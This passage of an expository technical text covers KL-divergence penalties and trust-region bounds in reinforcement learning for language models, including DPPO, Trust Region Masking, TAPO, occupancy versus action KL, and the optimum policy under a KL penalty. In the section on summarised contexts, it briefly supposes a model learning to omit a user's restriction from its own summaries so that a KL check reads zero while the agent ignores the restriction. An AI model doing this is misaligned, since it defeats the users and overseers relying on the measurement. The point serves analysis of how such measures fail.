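| Square root of summed token KL | (4/3)T^1.5 δ | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Whole-response KL | 2T√(δK) | T | 8.2 |
| Whole-response total variation | 4TεW | T | 4.1 |

The last two rows depend on more than the length and the per-token KL. The 8.2 assumes the whole-response KL, K, is 0.01, and the 4.1 assumes ε is 0.005 and W is 0.05. With K at 0.01, the average token KL is about one fortieth of the maximum. If every token reached the maximum, K would be 0.41 and the third bound would be 52. That bound grows linearly with T only if K stays fixed as responses get longer. If the average token KL stays fixed instead, K grows with T and the bound grows as T^1.5 again.

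Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound that uses the average total variation at each position instead of the largest. This helps when the policies differ at only a few tokens.

### What a bound above 1 guarantees

With rewards between 0 and 1, no change in policy can alter the expected reward by more than 1. An error bound of 4.1 certifies an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1. If W is 0.05, the true gain is at most 0.05, so the error bound limits the predicted gain to 4.15, and the guarantee could apply only to predictions between 4.1 and 4.15. At these values, the guarantees are vacuous in practice, although Li and colleagues describe them as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses.

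With δ = 0.0001, the classical bound is below 1 only for responses of up to 100 tokens, and the T^1.5 bound only for up to about 380. For the T^1.5 bound to stay below 1 at 4,096 tokens, the per-token KL must be below about 3 millionths. Guaranteeing a gain of 0.01, which might be realistic for one update, would require a per-token KL about 100 times smaller still.

It is much easier to guarantee that the expected reward stays close to its old value than to guarantee that it improves. The change in expected reward is at most W, and therefore at most √(Tδ/2). This second bound is 0.45 for 4,096 tokens with a per-token KL of 0.0001, and 0.07 if the whole-response KL is 0.01. These bounds hold whatever the surrogate predicts, but they allow the reward to fall as well as rise.

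### Why an average can't control the maximum

The bounds in the table all depend on the largest divergence at any token, and a small average divergence doesn't imply a small maximum. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which one context occurs with probability p. If the two policies have a KL of 1 there and agree everywhere else, the whole-response KL is p. As p approaches zero, so does this average, but the maximum stays at 1.

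The disagreement in this example hardly affects the expected reward. If p is one in a million, changing what the policy does in that context can change the expected reward by at most one millionth. The maximum matters because the error bound multiplies a worst-case advantage by a worst-case shift, even if the two occur in different contexts.

Qi and colleagues prove a bound that uses only averages. For rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error is at most four times the expected sum of the per-token total variation distances along a response. With 4,096 tokens and a whole-response KL of 0.01, this bound could still be as large as 18.

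### When the sampling and training policies differ

The policy that generates responses differs from the policy being trained, even when they have the same parameters. Li and colleagues describe how fast text-generation software and training software round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and this can change a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The policies also differ because many systems keep generating text with old parameters while training continues.

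The most common safeguard is the clipping rule of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each sampled token, PPO calculates the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes the incentive to push it further outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 but moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the band, but moves 19%.

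Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks an update that would push a token's probability further from its earlier value once the estimated divergence at that token is too large. The simplest version estimates this divergence as the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

One test of stability used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so stable training should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. DPPO also collapsed when it measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of from those of the policy that generated the text.

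In a further test, they started from an unstable method and blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a poorly scored response. Blocking these updates, which were at most 0.5% of the total, stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. This suggests that a few very large changes can matter more than the average change, at least for stability.

Trust Region Masking, a method from Li and colleagues, discards a whole response if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Ignoring only that token would leave the two policies just as far apart, and the rest of the response would still come from the wrong distribution.

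The formal guarantee requires the KL to be below the threshold in every context the policy can reach, in which case no responses are discarded. If this condition fails, the error bound no longer applies, and Li and colleagues show that even a very low rejection rate doesn't limit the resulting error. They recommend checking that training accepts more than 70% of responses. This check may give a useful warning, but even a single rejection shows that the condition fails.

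They also give a guarantee that doesn't need this condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the certified gain. Rejecting 30% of responses would lower that gain by 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

Discarding whole responses also removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, training rejects about 4% of 400-token responses and 34% of 4,096-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that use length-normalised averages to reduce this bias.

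In their experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, masking kept training on mathematics stable, while PPO's clipping made the mismatch worse. Masking worked with either a maximum token KL of 0.05 or an average of 0.001. When these thresholds were doubled, neither was enough alone, but using both worked. The guarantee doesn't account for these results, because for a 4,096-token response with a token KL of 0.05, the best bound from length and token KL alone is about 2,600.

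### Correcting for the change in visitation

Another approach is to reweight the data to represent the contexts the new policy would visit. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* that this might be needed. They trained a model with GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The ratio of new to old probabilities for single tokens stayed fairly stable along the response, but the ratio for whole contexts moved steadily away from 1 at later positions.

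In a token tree, only one sequence leads to each context, so the exact correction is simple. If ρ_i is the ratio of new to old probability for token i, then

d_π(context at t)/d_old(context at t) = ρ_1 ρ_2 ⋯ ρ_{t−1}

Multiplying by ρ_t also corrects for the choice of the current token, so the full weight is R_t, the product of the first t ratios.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the whole response as one action. The prompts are then the only states, so a surrogate with exact whole-response ratios has no visitation error. It still includes a penalty on the KL between response distributions. These ratios vary enormously between samples, which is the remaining difficulty.

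To calculate this variance, Cai and colleagues assume that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The variance of R_t is then e^(tσ²) − 1. A per-token KL of 0.0001 corresponds to σ² = 0.0002, which gives a variance of 1.3 after 4,096 tokens and 54 after 20,000. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,024 responses with a weight variance of 54 give an estimate about as precise as 19 unweighted ones would. If the per-token KL is ten times larger, the variance after 4,096 tokens is about 3,600.

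Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO) therefore replaces the product R_t with its geometric mean, R_t^(1/t), whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/t. It also narrows the clipping band from 0.2 on either side of 1 at the first token to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it at the last token.

The geometric mean no longer meaningfully corrects for visitation. If the new policy reaches a context at token 1,000 three times as often as the old one, the exact context weight is 3, but the geometric mean of token ratios whose product is 3 is 1.0011. If it reaches the context a third as often, the geometric mean is 0.9989. At any given position, the geometric mean ranks contexts in the right order but gives them almost equal weight. It also shrinks the correction for the current token, which token-level methods such as GRPO leave intact.

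The clipping band retains some information about visitation because it blocks some updates when the average log ratio has moved too far. But the limit is very loose. An upper limit of 1.0004 on the geometric mean allows the exact product to reach about 3,000 by the end of a 20,000-token response. TAPO is better understood as a filter on accumulated drift than as a way of averaging over the new policy's visits.

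The experiments show that the filter helps. Training with the exact product was highly unstable, and removing extreme ratios didn't prevent collapse. Taking the geometric mean over only the earlier tokens while leaving the current token's ratio intact didn't work either. Without clipping, training collapsed even with the full geometric mean.

Cai and colleagues compared TAPO with ten other algorithms on four mathematics and four coding benchmarks, all starting from Qwen3-8B-Base. These are the average scores for some of them:

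| Method | Ratio or divergence it limits | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Single-token ratio | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the whole response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | Estimated divergence at each token | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Single-token ratio with a different clipping rule | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| TAPO | Geometric mean up to the current token | 41.0 | 58.6 |

TAPO's mathematics average was 48% above GRPO's, but only half a point above RIPO's, which does not account for earlier tokens. RIPO scored slightly higher on two of the four mathematics benchmarks. TAPO's lead was clearer in coding, and it also had the best mathematics averages on two smaller models.

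Accounting for visitation probably does not explain most of TAPO's gain over GRPO. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, varied how training measures divergence at each token. Their best version weights each token's KL contribution by its old probability and does not correct for earlier tokens. It improved on standard GRPO by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding, slightly more than TAPO's reported gains of 48% and 12%.

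## KL between actions, between trajectories and between visited states

The KL divergence between two policies can compare their action probabilities, their whole trajectories, or the states and actions they visit. Papers call any of these three divergences the "KL to the reference", although in the running example the largest is 100 times the smallest.

- The average action KL compares the action probabilities in each state and averages over the states that the new policy visits: K_avg = Σ_s d_π(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))
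- The summed action KL adds up the same divergences along a trajectory, with discounting: K_sum = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t)) ] = K_avg/(1 − γ)
- The occupancy KL compares the two occupancy measures: K_occ = KL(μ_π ‖ μ_ref)

The occupancy KL always lies between the other two:

K_avg ≤ K_occ ≤ K_sum

In the running example, the two policies' on-task action probabilities have a KL of 0.0039, and the new policy is on task 33.6% of the time, so K_avg is 0.0013. K_occ is 0.058 and K_sum is 0.131.

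Confusing these KLs can produce a false guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the return of a reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(K_occ/2), which is 0.170 here, and the true change is 0.167. Using K_sum instead gives a looser but still valid bound of 0.256. Using K_avg gives 0.026, which is not a valid bound because it is less than a sixth of the true change.

### Why the occupancy KL lies between the other two

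Since μ_π(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a | s), the logarithm of μ_π/μ_ref is log(d_π/d_ref) plus log(π/π_ref), and averaging over μ_π gives the chain rule:

K_occ = KL(d_π ‖ d_ref) + K_avg

A KL divergence is never negative, so K_occ is at least K_avg. In the running example, differences in which states the agent visits contribute 0.0568 to the occupancy KL, and differences in its actions in those states contribute only 0.0013.

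Moulin and Neu (2023) prove the upper bound in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*. Their proof, like that of the total variation bound, starts from the equation for visits, in which each policy's state visitation is a mixture of starting states (weight 1 − γ) and next states (weight γ).

The proof uses two general properties of KL. The first is joint convexity: the KL between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the KLs between their components. Both policies have the same starting states, so that component contributes nothing. The second is the data-processing inequality: passing two distributions through the same random process can't increase the KL between them. Here the process is the environment's transition to the next state. Together they give

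KL(d_π ‖ d_ref) ≤ γ K_occ

Substituting this into the chain rule gives K_occ ≤ γK_occ + K_avg, which rearranges to K_occ ≤ K_avg/(1 − γ) = K_sum.

### What the gap consists of

A second proof of the upper bound explains the difference between K_sum and K_occ. It uses runs that stop with probability 1 − γ after each step, so their last state and action follow the occupancy measure. K_sum is the KL between the two policies' distributions over *whole* runs. The transition and stopping probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the probability ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. Step t occurs with probability γ^t, which is its weight in K_sum.

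Going from K_sum to K_occ therefore means discarding everything about the run except its last state and action. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that discarding information in this way lowers the KL by the expected KL between the two distributions of the discarded part, given the part that is kept.

In the running example the loss is 0.073, and all of it concerns how many steps the agent spent on task. The last state shows whether the agent has left, but not when. If the state included a counter of on-task steps, K_occ would rise to 0.131 without any change in the agent's behaviour. K_sum would stay the same, because neither policy uses the counter.

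The loss is much larger when the environment soon undoes a deviation, as when an off-task agent returns to the task with probability 0.5 per step:

| | K_avg | K_occ | K_sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task agent never returns | 0.0013 | 0.058 | 0.131 |
| Off-task agent returns with probability 0.5 | 0.0038 | 0.011 | 0.377 |

The action KL between the policies is nearly three times as large in the second environment as in the first, because the agent spends more time in the one state where the policies disagree, but the difference in their visits is only a fifth as large. A penalty on action KL would therefore be stricter in the environment where deviating does less harm. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related theorem, that action penalties can't in general guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

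### When each bound is exact

K_occ equals K_avg when both policies visit the same states equally often. This happens whenever actions don't affect later states, as with an agent that only forecasts the weather. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses such a case to prove that a difference between two policies does not by itself guarantee any minimum difference in state visitation.

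At the other end, K_occ equals K_sum when each state reveals the entire sequence of actions that led to it. Lemma A.7 of Laidlaw and colleagues proves this for deterministic environments in which only one action sequence leads to each state, which includes the token tree. The visitation of a state-action pair at depth t is (1 − γ)γ^t times the product of the action probabilities along the path. The factor (1 − γ)γ^t cancels from the ratio between the policies, so the log ratio is a sum over all the actions so far. An action at depth i appears in this sum at every depth from i onwards, which gives it a total weight of

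(1 − γ) Σ_{t≥i} γ^t = γ^i

This is also its weight in K_sum. The lemma assumes a single starting state, but the result also holds for random prompts, because both policies receive the same prompts and every state contains its prompt.

By the lemma, action KL and occupancy KL are equivalent for language models up to a constant factor, which summaries sometimes omit. The RLHF penalty in the same paper is the *average* action KL, which on the token tree is 1 − γ times the occupancy KL. Replacing the average action KL with the occupancy KL without adjusting the coefficient would make the penalty 100 times stronger at γ = 0.99.

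If the whole response is one action, even this factor disappears. Neither policy affects the distribution of prompts, and γ is 0, so all three quantities are equal. This is Lemma A.6, which holds for every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared.

Lemma A.7 holds only for KL, because it relies on the logarithm to turn products into sums. Suppose two policies choose each of 1,000 tokens independently of the others, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token. The per-token values add up to 10, but the chi-squared divergence between whole responses is 1.01^1000 − 1, or about 21,000.

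### Equal weights on every token

The equality in Lemma A.7 also depends on geometric discounting. With γ = 1, each of the T positions in a response can have a weight of 1/T instead. Let k_i be the expected KL at token i. The KL between the two distributions over contexts at position t is the sum of k_i over the earlier tokens, as Li and colleagues note. Adding the KL at token t itself and averaging over positions gives

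K_occ = Σ_i k_i (T − i + 1)/T

The first token has weight 1 and the last has weight 1/T, because changing the first token affects every later context and changing the last affects none. In a 4,096-token response, a KL of 0.1 at the first token alone gives an occupancy KL of 0.1, while the same KL at the last token alone gives 0.000024. If the KL is spread evenly across tokens, K_occ is about half the unweighted sum of the per-token KLs.

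The plain sum is 0.1 wherever the change occurs, and so is the KL between complete responses. If the reward depends only on the finished response, as it usually does in RLHF, the plain sum is the better measure. The position-weighted sum is more useful when the partial texts matter too, for example when some rewards are given before the response is finished.

### Tools with random output

Laidlaw and colleagues expected action and occupancy penalties to differ once developers trained language-model agents over several turns or with tools. These settings break the conditions of Lemma A.7, but the difference between the penalties depends on what counts as a state.

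Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove that the KL between two policies' trajectory distributions is the sum of the expected action KLs, even when the environment is random. The proof uses the same cancellation as above, since the probability of each user reply or tool output appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the state is the full transcript so far, the summed token KL measures the change in visited states exactly, up to the choice of weights. If the state omits part of the transcript, several transcripts can share a state, and the sum can overstate the change. The average action KL can understate this change but not overstate it, if the state includes everything the policy sees.

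Suppose an agent sends a tool one of two queries. The new policy sends the first with probability 0.9 and the reference sends it with probability 0.5, which gives a KL of 0.368. The tool fails half the time, whichever query it receives. If the transcript records the query, the KL between the states after the call is also 0.368. If the state keeps only the tool's output, failures look the same after either query, and the KL between states falls to 0.184. The token penalty is then twice the KL between visited states.

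The sum should include only the tokens the policy writes. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment's tokens as part of the history but not as actions. Including the tool's tokens in the KL would also compare how the two models predict the tool's output, and those predictions don't affect which states either agent visits.

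The summed KL is the same whether an action is a token or a complete turn, because the KL of a turn is the sum of its expected token KLs. The average KL per action depends on that choice. The search agent that Ren and colleagues analysed took about eight turns per task. If each turn had 200 tokens and the summed KL were 1.6, the average would be 0.2 per turn but 0.001 per token.

### Different routes to the same state

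A coding agent may make two edits in either order and end with the same file. Suppose the new policy makes the first edit first with probability 0.9, the reference does so with probability 0.5, and the policies otherwise agree. The summed action KL, which the token penalty uses, is again 0.368. If the state is the transcript, the difference lasts for the rest of the episode, but if the state is the file, it lasts for only one step. In the second case, the occupancy KL is 0.0073 at γ = 0.99, so the token penalty overstates the change in occupancy by a factor of 50.

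Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, define the state as the full history of commands and outputs, so the two orders remain distinct. They assume that code execution is deterministic, so the probability of a transcript equals the probability of the model's own part of it. The KL doesn't need this assumption, because the output probabilities cancel. But their objective also rewards entropy, and the entropy of a transcript includes any randomness in the tools.

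*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) replaces the history-based state with a compact one meant to hold everything relevant to future decisions. After each action, a transition function computes the next state, and the model receives only that state as input. For a coding agent, the state might be a snapshot of the code with its latest test results, and for a mathematical proof, it might be the set of lemmas established so far.

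They tested this on logic puzzles, training Qwen3-4B with the same reinforcement learning algorithm in both versions. Accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku, from 2.5% to 76.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs.

Redefining the state in this way breaks the token-tree equality, because many move orders lead to the same board. Take a Sudoku grid with ten empty cells. The reference fills them in a random order, the new policy fills them from left to right, and both always enter the correct digits. With equal weights on the ten moves, the KLs are:

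| Quantity | KL |
|---|---|
| Average action KL | 1.5 |
| Occupancy KL, state is the board | 5.3 |
| Occupancy KL, state is the move history | 10.2 |
| Summed action KL | 15.1 |

The summed action KL is 15.1, the logarithm of the 10! possible orders. The KL between boards rises to 5.5 after five moves, when the reference could have reached any of 252 boards, and falls back to zero at the solved grid. If only the solution matters, the entire penalty comes from a harmless difference in order.

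Changing the model's input doesn't remove this penalty, because the regularised objective that Yuan and Xie describe uses the KL between trajectories, which still counts every difference in move order. Penalising the KL between visited boards would be a separate change, and their accuracy results don't test it.

### Summarised and truncated contexts

When a transcript grows too long, an agent system may drop its oldest tokens or replace them with a summary. Many transcripts then lead to the same context, so the summed token KL can overstate the change in the contexts the model receives. An early difference still affects those contexts if it influenced the text that remains.

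Defining the state as the retained context may also be too narrow. If an agent deletes a file and the command later drops out of its context, the file is still missing. Including the file system in the state would distinguish situations where the context is the same but the files differ. The second proof of the upper bound still applies, because it covers any quantity that depends on the run, whether or not that quantity appears in the model's context.

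The KL calculation also depends on who writes the summary. If a fixed program or a separate frozen model writes it, the summary is part of the environment and its probabilities cancel. If the model in training writes it, the summary's tokens are actions, and a penalty that skips them can understate the change. For example, the model might learn to leave a user's restriction out of its summaries. If its later actions matched the reference exactly given those summaries, the measured KL would be zero even though the agent now ignores the restriction.

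Another way to merge texts is by what they lead to. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, studied an agent that chooses the next of eight safety tests, and another that chooses among twelve steps in solving a physics problem. A parser maps each response to the test or step it selects, so many differently worded responses count as the same transition. By the chain rule,

response KL = KL between choices + expected KL between wordings, given the choice

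If a new policy differs from the reference only in its wording, the response KL is positive but the KL between choices is zero. Song and Zhu's theory applies the penalty only to choices. This is valid for an ideal optimum, because changing the wording increases the response KL without increasing the reward, so the best policy keeps the reference's wording for each choice. After Song and Zhu fitted the strength of the penalty, the theory's predicted changes in transition probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89 in the two tasks. Transition probabilities don't measure whether the wording stayed the same, so the two KLs may still differ in real training.

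### Conversations with a user

Lang and colleagues define the state of a conversation as the whole dialogue so far. The user's replies are random, but they depend on the dialogue in the same way under both policies, so the summed token KL equals the KL between the two policies' distributions over the dialogues they reach. It is an upper bound on the KL for anything that depends on the dialogue but contains less information, such as whether the user ends up misinformed. If the summed KL is 0.02, the probability that the user ends up misinformed can differ by at most 0.1 between the two policies.

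This reasoning fails if users respond differently to the same text, perhaps because they have heard that a new model is less reliable. The token KL doesn't include this change in user behaviour, so the penalty can understate how much the visited dialogues change.

The token KL can also be too low when training uses logged dialogues and updates the model on one turn at a time. Suppose the new policy raises a certain topic in its first reply with probability 0.5, while the reference does so with probability 0.01. The KL of the first reply is then 1.61. In the second reply, the KL is 2 if the topic has come up and 0 if it hasn't. The summed KL is 1.61 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.61 in the new policy's own conversations, but 1.61 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.63 when measured on dialogues logged from the reference. Including the full dialogue in the state doesn't correct this error, because the average is still over the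 states the reference visits.

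## The best policy under a KL penalty

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty depends on which KL the objective includes. For an action KL, the best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's action probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. For an occupancy KL, a similar formula applies to visits, but agents can't choose their visits freely. A formula that leaves out this constraint can describe visits that no policy produces.

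### Which visits are possible

The equation for visits determines which distributions over state-action pairs a policy can produce. For a general non-negative μ, it is

Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These equations, one for each state, are called the flow constraints. Adding them up over all states gives Σ μ = 1, so normalisation needs no constraint of its own.

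The policy π(a | s) = μ(s, a)/d(s), with d(s) = Σ_b μ(s, b), has occupancy measure μ. To prove this, we can write the flow constraints as d = (1 − γ)ρ + γP_π d. The state visitation d_π solves the same equation, so the difference x = d − d_π satisfies x = γP_π x. The transition matrix P_π can't increase the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, and multiplying by γ < 1 shrinks that sum unless x is zero. Therefore x = 0 and d = d_π.

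Because the constraints are linear, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) treat safety limits, exploration bonuses and imitation as problems on the same polytope, each with a different objective or extra constraints.

### Reward maximisation as a linear program

Without a penalty, the problem is to maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to the flow constraints. Give each constraint a multiplier V(s), add it to the objective and collect the terms that contain μ(s, a):

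(1 − γ) Σ_s ρ(s)V(s) + Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − V(s) ]

If a square bracket were positive, raising μ there would increase the sum without limit. The dual problem therefore minimises the first term subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for every s and a

The smallest V that satisfies this is the value function of the best policy. The best policy uses only actions for which the two sides are equal.

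The multiplier V(s) is also how much the best return would rise for each extra unit of visits that started in s. In the running example, if the agent can choose freely whether to stay on task, V is 100 on task and 0 off task. All runs start on task, which contributes 0.01 units of visits, so the best return is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

### Averaging policies does not average visits

Take one policy that never leaves the task and another that leaves with probability 0.02 per step:

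| | Probability of leaving | On-task visitation |
|---|---|---|
| Never leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with probability 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.336 |
| Average of their action probabilities | 0.01 | 0.503 |
| Average of their visits | 0.005 | 0.668 |

An agent can produce the average of the two policies' visits by tossing a coin at the start and following one policy for the whole run. A single policy can produce the same visits if it weights the two policies by how often each is on task. The policy that never leaves accounts for three quarters of the on-task visits, so the combined policy's probability of leaving is a quarter of 0.02, or 0.005.

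A linear program over occupancy measures becomes a hard problem when posed over policies. Milosevic and Scherf point out that the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so training can only be expected to find a local optimum. If a whole response counts as one action, averaging two policies also averages their occupancy measures, because neither policy affects which prompts arrive. However, averaging two networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their policies.

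### The action penalty is convex

As a function of the occupancy measure, the average action KL is

K_avg(μ) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) log [ μ(s, a) / (π_ref(a | s) Σ_b μ(s, b)) ]

This is convex, although that isn't obvious because the policy is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on μ. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) proved it for general environments. Earlier proofs covered only episodic tasks in which the state includes the time.

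Their proof starts from the derivative. Changing μ(s, a) also changes the policy in s, but those effects cancel, which leaves

∂K_avg/∂μ(s, a) = log [ π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ]

At μ, K_avg exceeds the tangent taken at another occupancy measure μ′ by the average action KL from the policy of μ to the policy of μ′. A KL is never negative, so K_avg never falls below any of its tangents, which makes it convex.

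In the example above, the two policies have average action KLs to the reference of 0.0101 and 0.0013, with a mean of 0.0057. The policy whose visits are the average of theirs has an average action KL of only 0.0010.

The return is linear in μ and the penalty is convex, so any local optimum over occupancy measures of the return minus β times the penalty is also global. We can therefore find the optimum by setting derivatives to zero.

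### The optimum for whole responses

If the whole response is one action, the best policy for a prompt x is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula, solve for the reward and substitute it into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and for any policy π

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

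The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*. A suboptimal policy loses exactly β times its KL to the optimum. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) uses this form of the identity to analyse reasoning models.

A difference of Δ in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response that the reference policy never gives remains impossible whatever its reward.

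If developers replace the reference with the newly trained optimum and train again, the exponents add. Ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. The KL to the latest reference could therefore stay small in every round while the policy moves far from the original model.

We can also sample from π* without training, using a standard rejection rule restated in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025). We draw a response from the reference and keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. The kept responses follow π* exactly, but when β is small we may discard nearly all the responses we draw.

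Best-of-N sampling avoids this by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Anil and colleagues show that the resulting policy is also the optimum of a KL-regularised objective, but for a different reward that depends only on how responses rank. If scores have no ties, that reward is β(N − 1) times the logarithm of the share of reference responses that score lower.

### Correct and incorrect answers

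With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). If the reference is correct 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the optimal policy is correct 64.9% of the time. The rejection rule gives the same figure because it keeps every correct answer and 13.5% of the incorrect ones, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135) ≈ 0.649.

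Tan and Hong study the path of policies π_λ ∝ π_ref exp(λr), which leads from the reference at λ = 0 to the optimum at λ = 1/β. They prove that the KL between the optimum and any policy on this path equals the KL between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two policies' accuracies. Their proof integrates along the path, but there is a shorter argument. All policies on the path have the same conditional distribution over correct answers, and the same one over incorrect answers. They differ only in how much probability they give to each group, so by the chain rule only that difference contributes to the KL. This argument works with the two policies in either order, whereas their theorem puts the optimum first and the loss identity puts it second.

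Suppose training has reached an accuracy of 50% along this path, compared with 64.9% for the optimal policy. The KL divergence between the two is 0.046. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the policy's objective is therefore 0.5 × 0.046 = 0.023 below the optimum.

For policies off the path, the loss depends on more than accuracy. Suppose the reference has ten equally likely correct answers and the trained policy uses only one of them, again with 50% accuracy. The KL to the optimum rises by 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15, and the loss rises to 0.60.

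Tan and Hong justify the path by showing that an idealised form of training, natural gradient flow, follows it exactly. Their calculation assumes that each response's probability can move independently, but in a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so training may well leave the path.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that this is the better way to understand training with a KL penalty. In some cases π* is literally a Bayesian posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. At β = 0.5 the same evidence counts twice, so if one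 text is three times as likely as another to be inoffensive, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of nine.

Minimising the KL to π* is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution that a model can represent. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), uses this to explain where the penalty comes from. Maximising reward alone would put all probability on the highest-scoring responses, but with the penalty the target is a full distribution. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* groups KL-regularised training with methods that first specify a target distribution and then approximate it.

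This interpretation describes the optimum but doesn't show that it is desirable. If the reward captured everything people cared about, including variety, there would be no reason to pull the policy towards the reference. The posterior is worth targeting only if the reference contains something that the reward leaves out, such as fluency or factual knowledge.

Training also may not reach the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold. Stopping early keeps the policy near the reference, but the proof that training converges to the posterior doesn't apply in that case.

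### The optimum for sequences of actions

When actions affect later states, the agent has to weigh an action's consequences as well as its immediate reward. The objective is now J(π) − βK_avg(π). As in the linear program, add a multiplier V(s) for each flow constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to μ(s, a) to zero gives

r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − V(s) − β log [ π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ] = 0

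Write Q(s, a) for the first two terms. The best policy is then

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

Since these probabilities must sum to one,

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

This is the soft value function, the best achievable sum of future rewards minus β times future action KLs. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the largest Q-value, as in the unpenalised problem. As β grows, it approaches the reference policy's value. Neu and colleagues derive the equivalent equations for long-run average reward and note that the theory also applies to discounted rewards.

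In the running example, values go up to 100, so β has to be large to have much effect. At β = 50, the soft value on task is 64.0:

| Policy | Probability of leaving | Return | Average action KL to reference | Return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0 | 0.503 |
| Optimum | 0.0028 | 0.781 | 0.0028 | 0.640 |
| Never leaves | 0 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.497 |

The policy with a perfect return scores slightly worse than the reference once the penalty counts.

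In text generation with γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the token-level formula gives the same policy as the whole-response formula. The factors exp((Q − V)/β) multiply along the response, and because Q at one token equals V at the next, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the final reward and the soft value of the prompt, β log Z(x).

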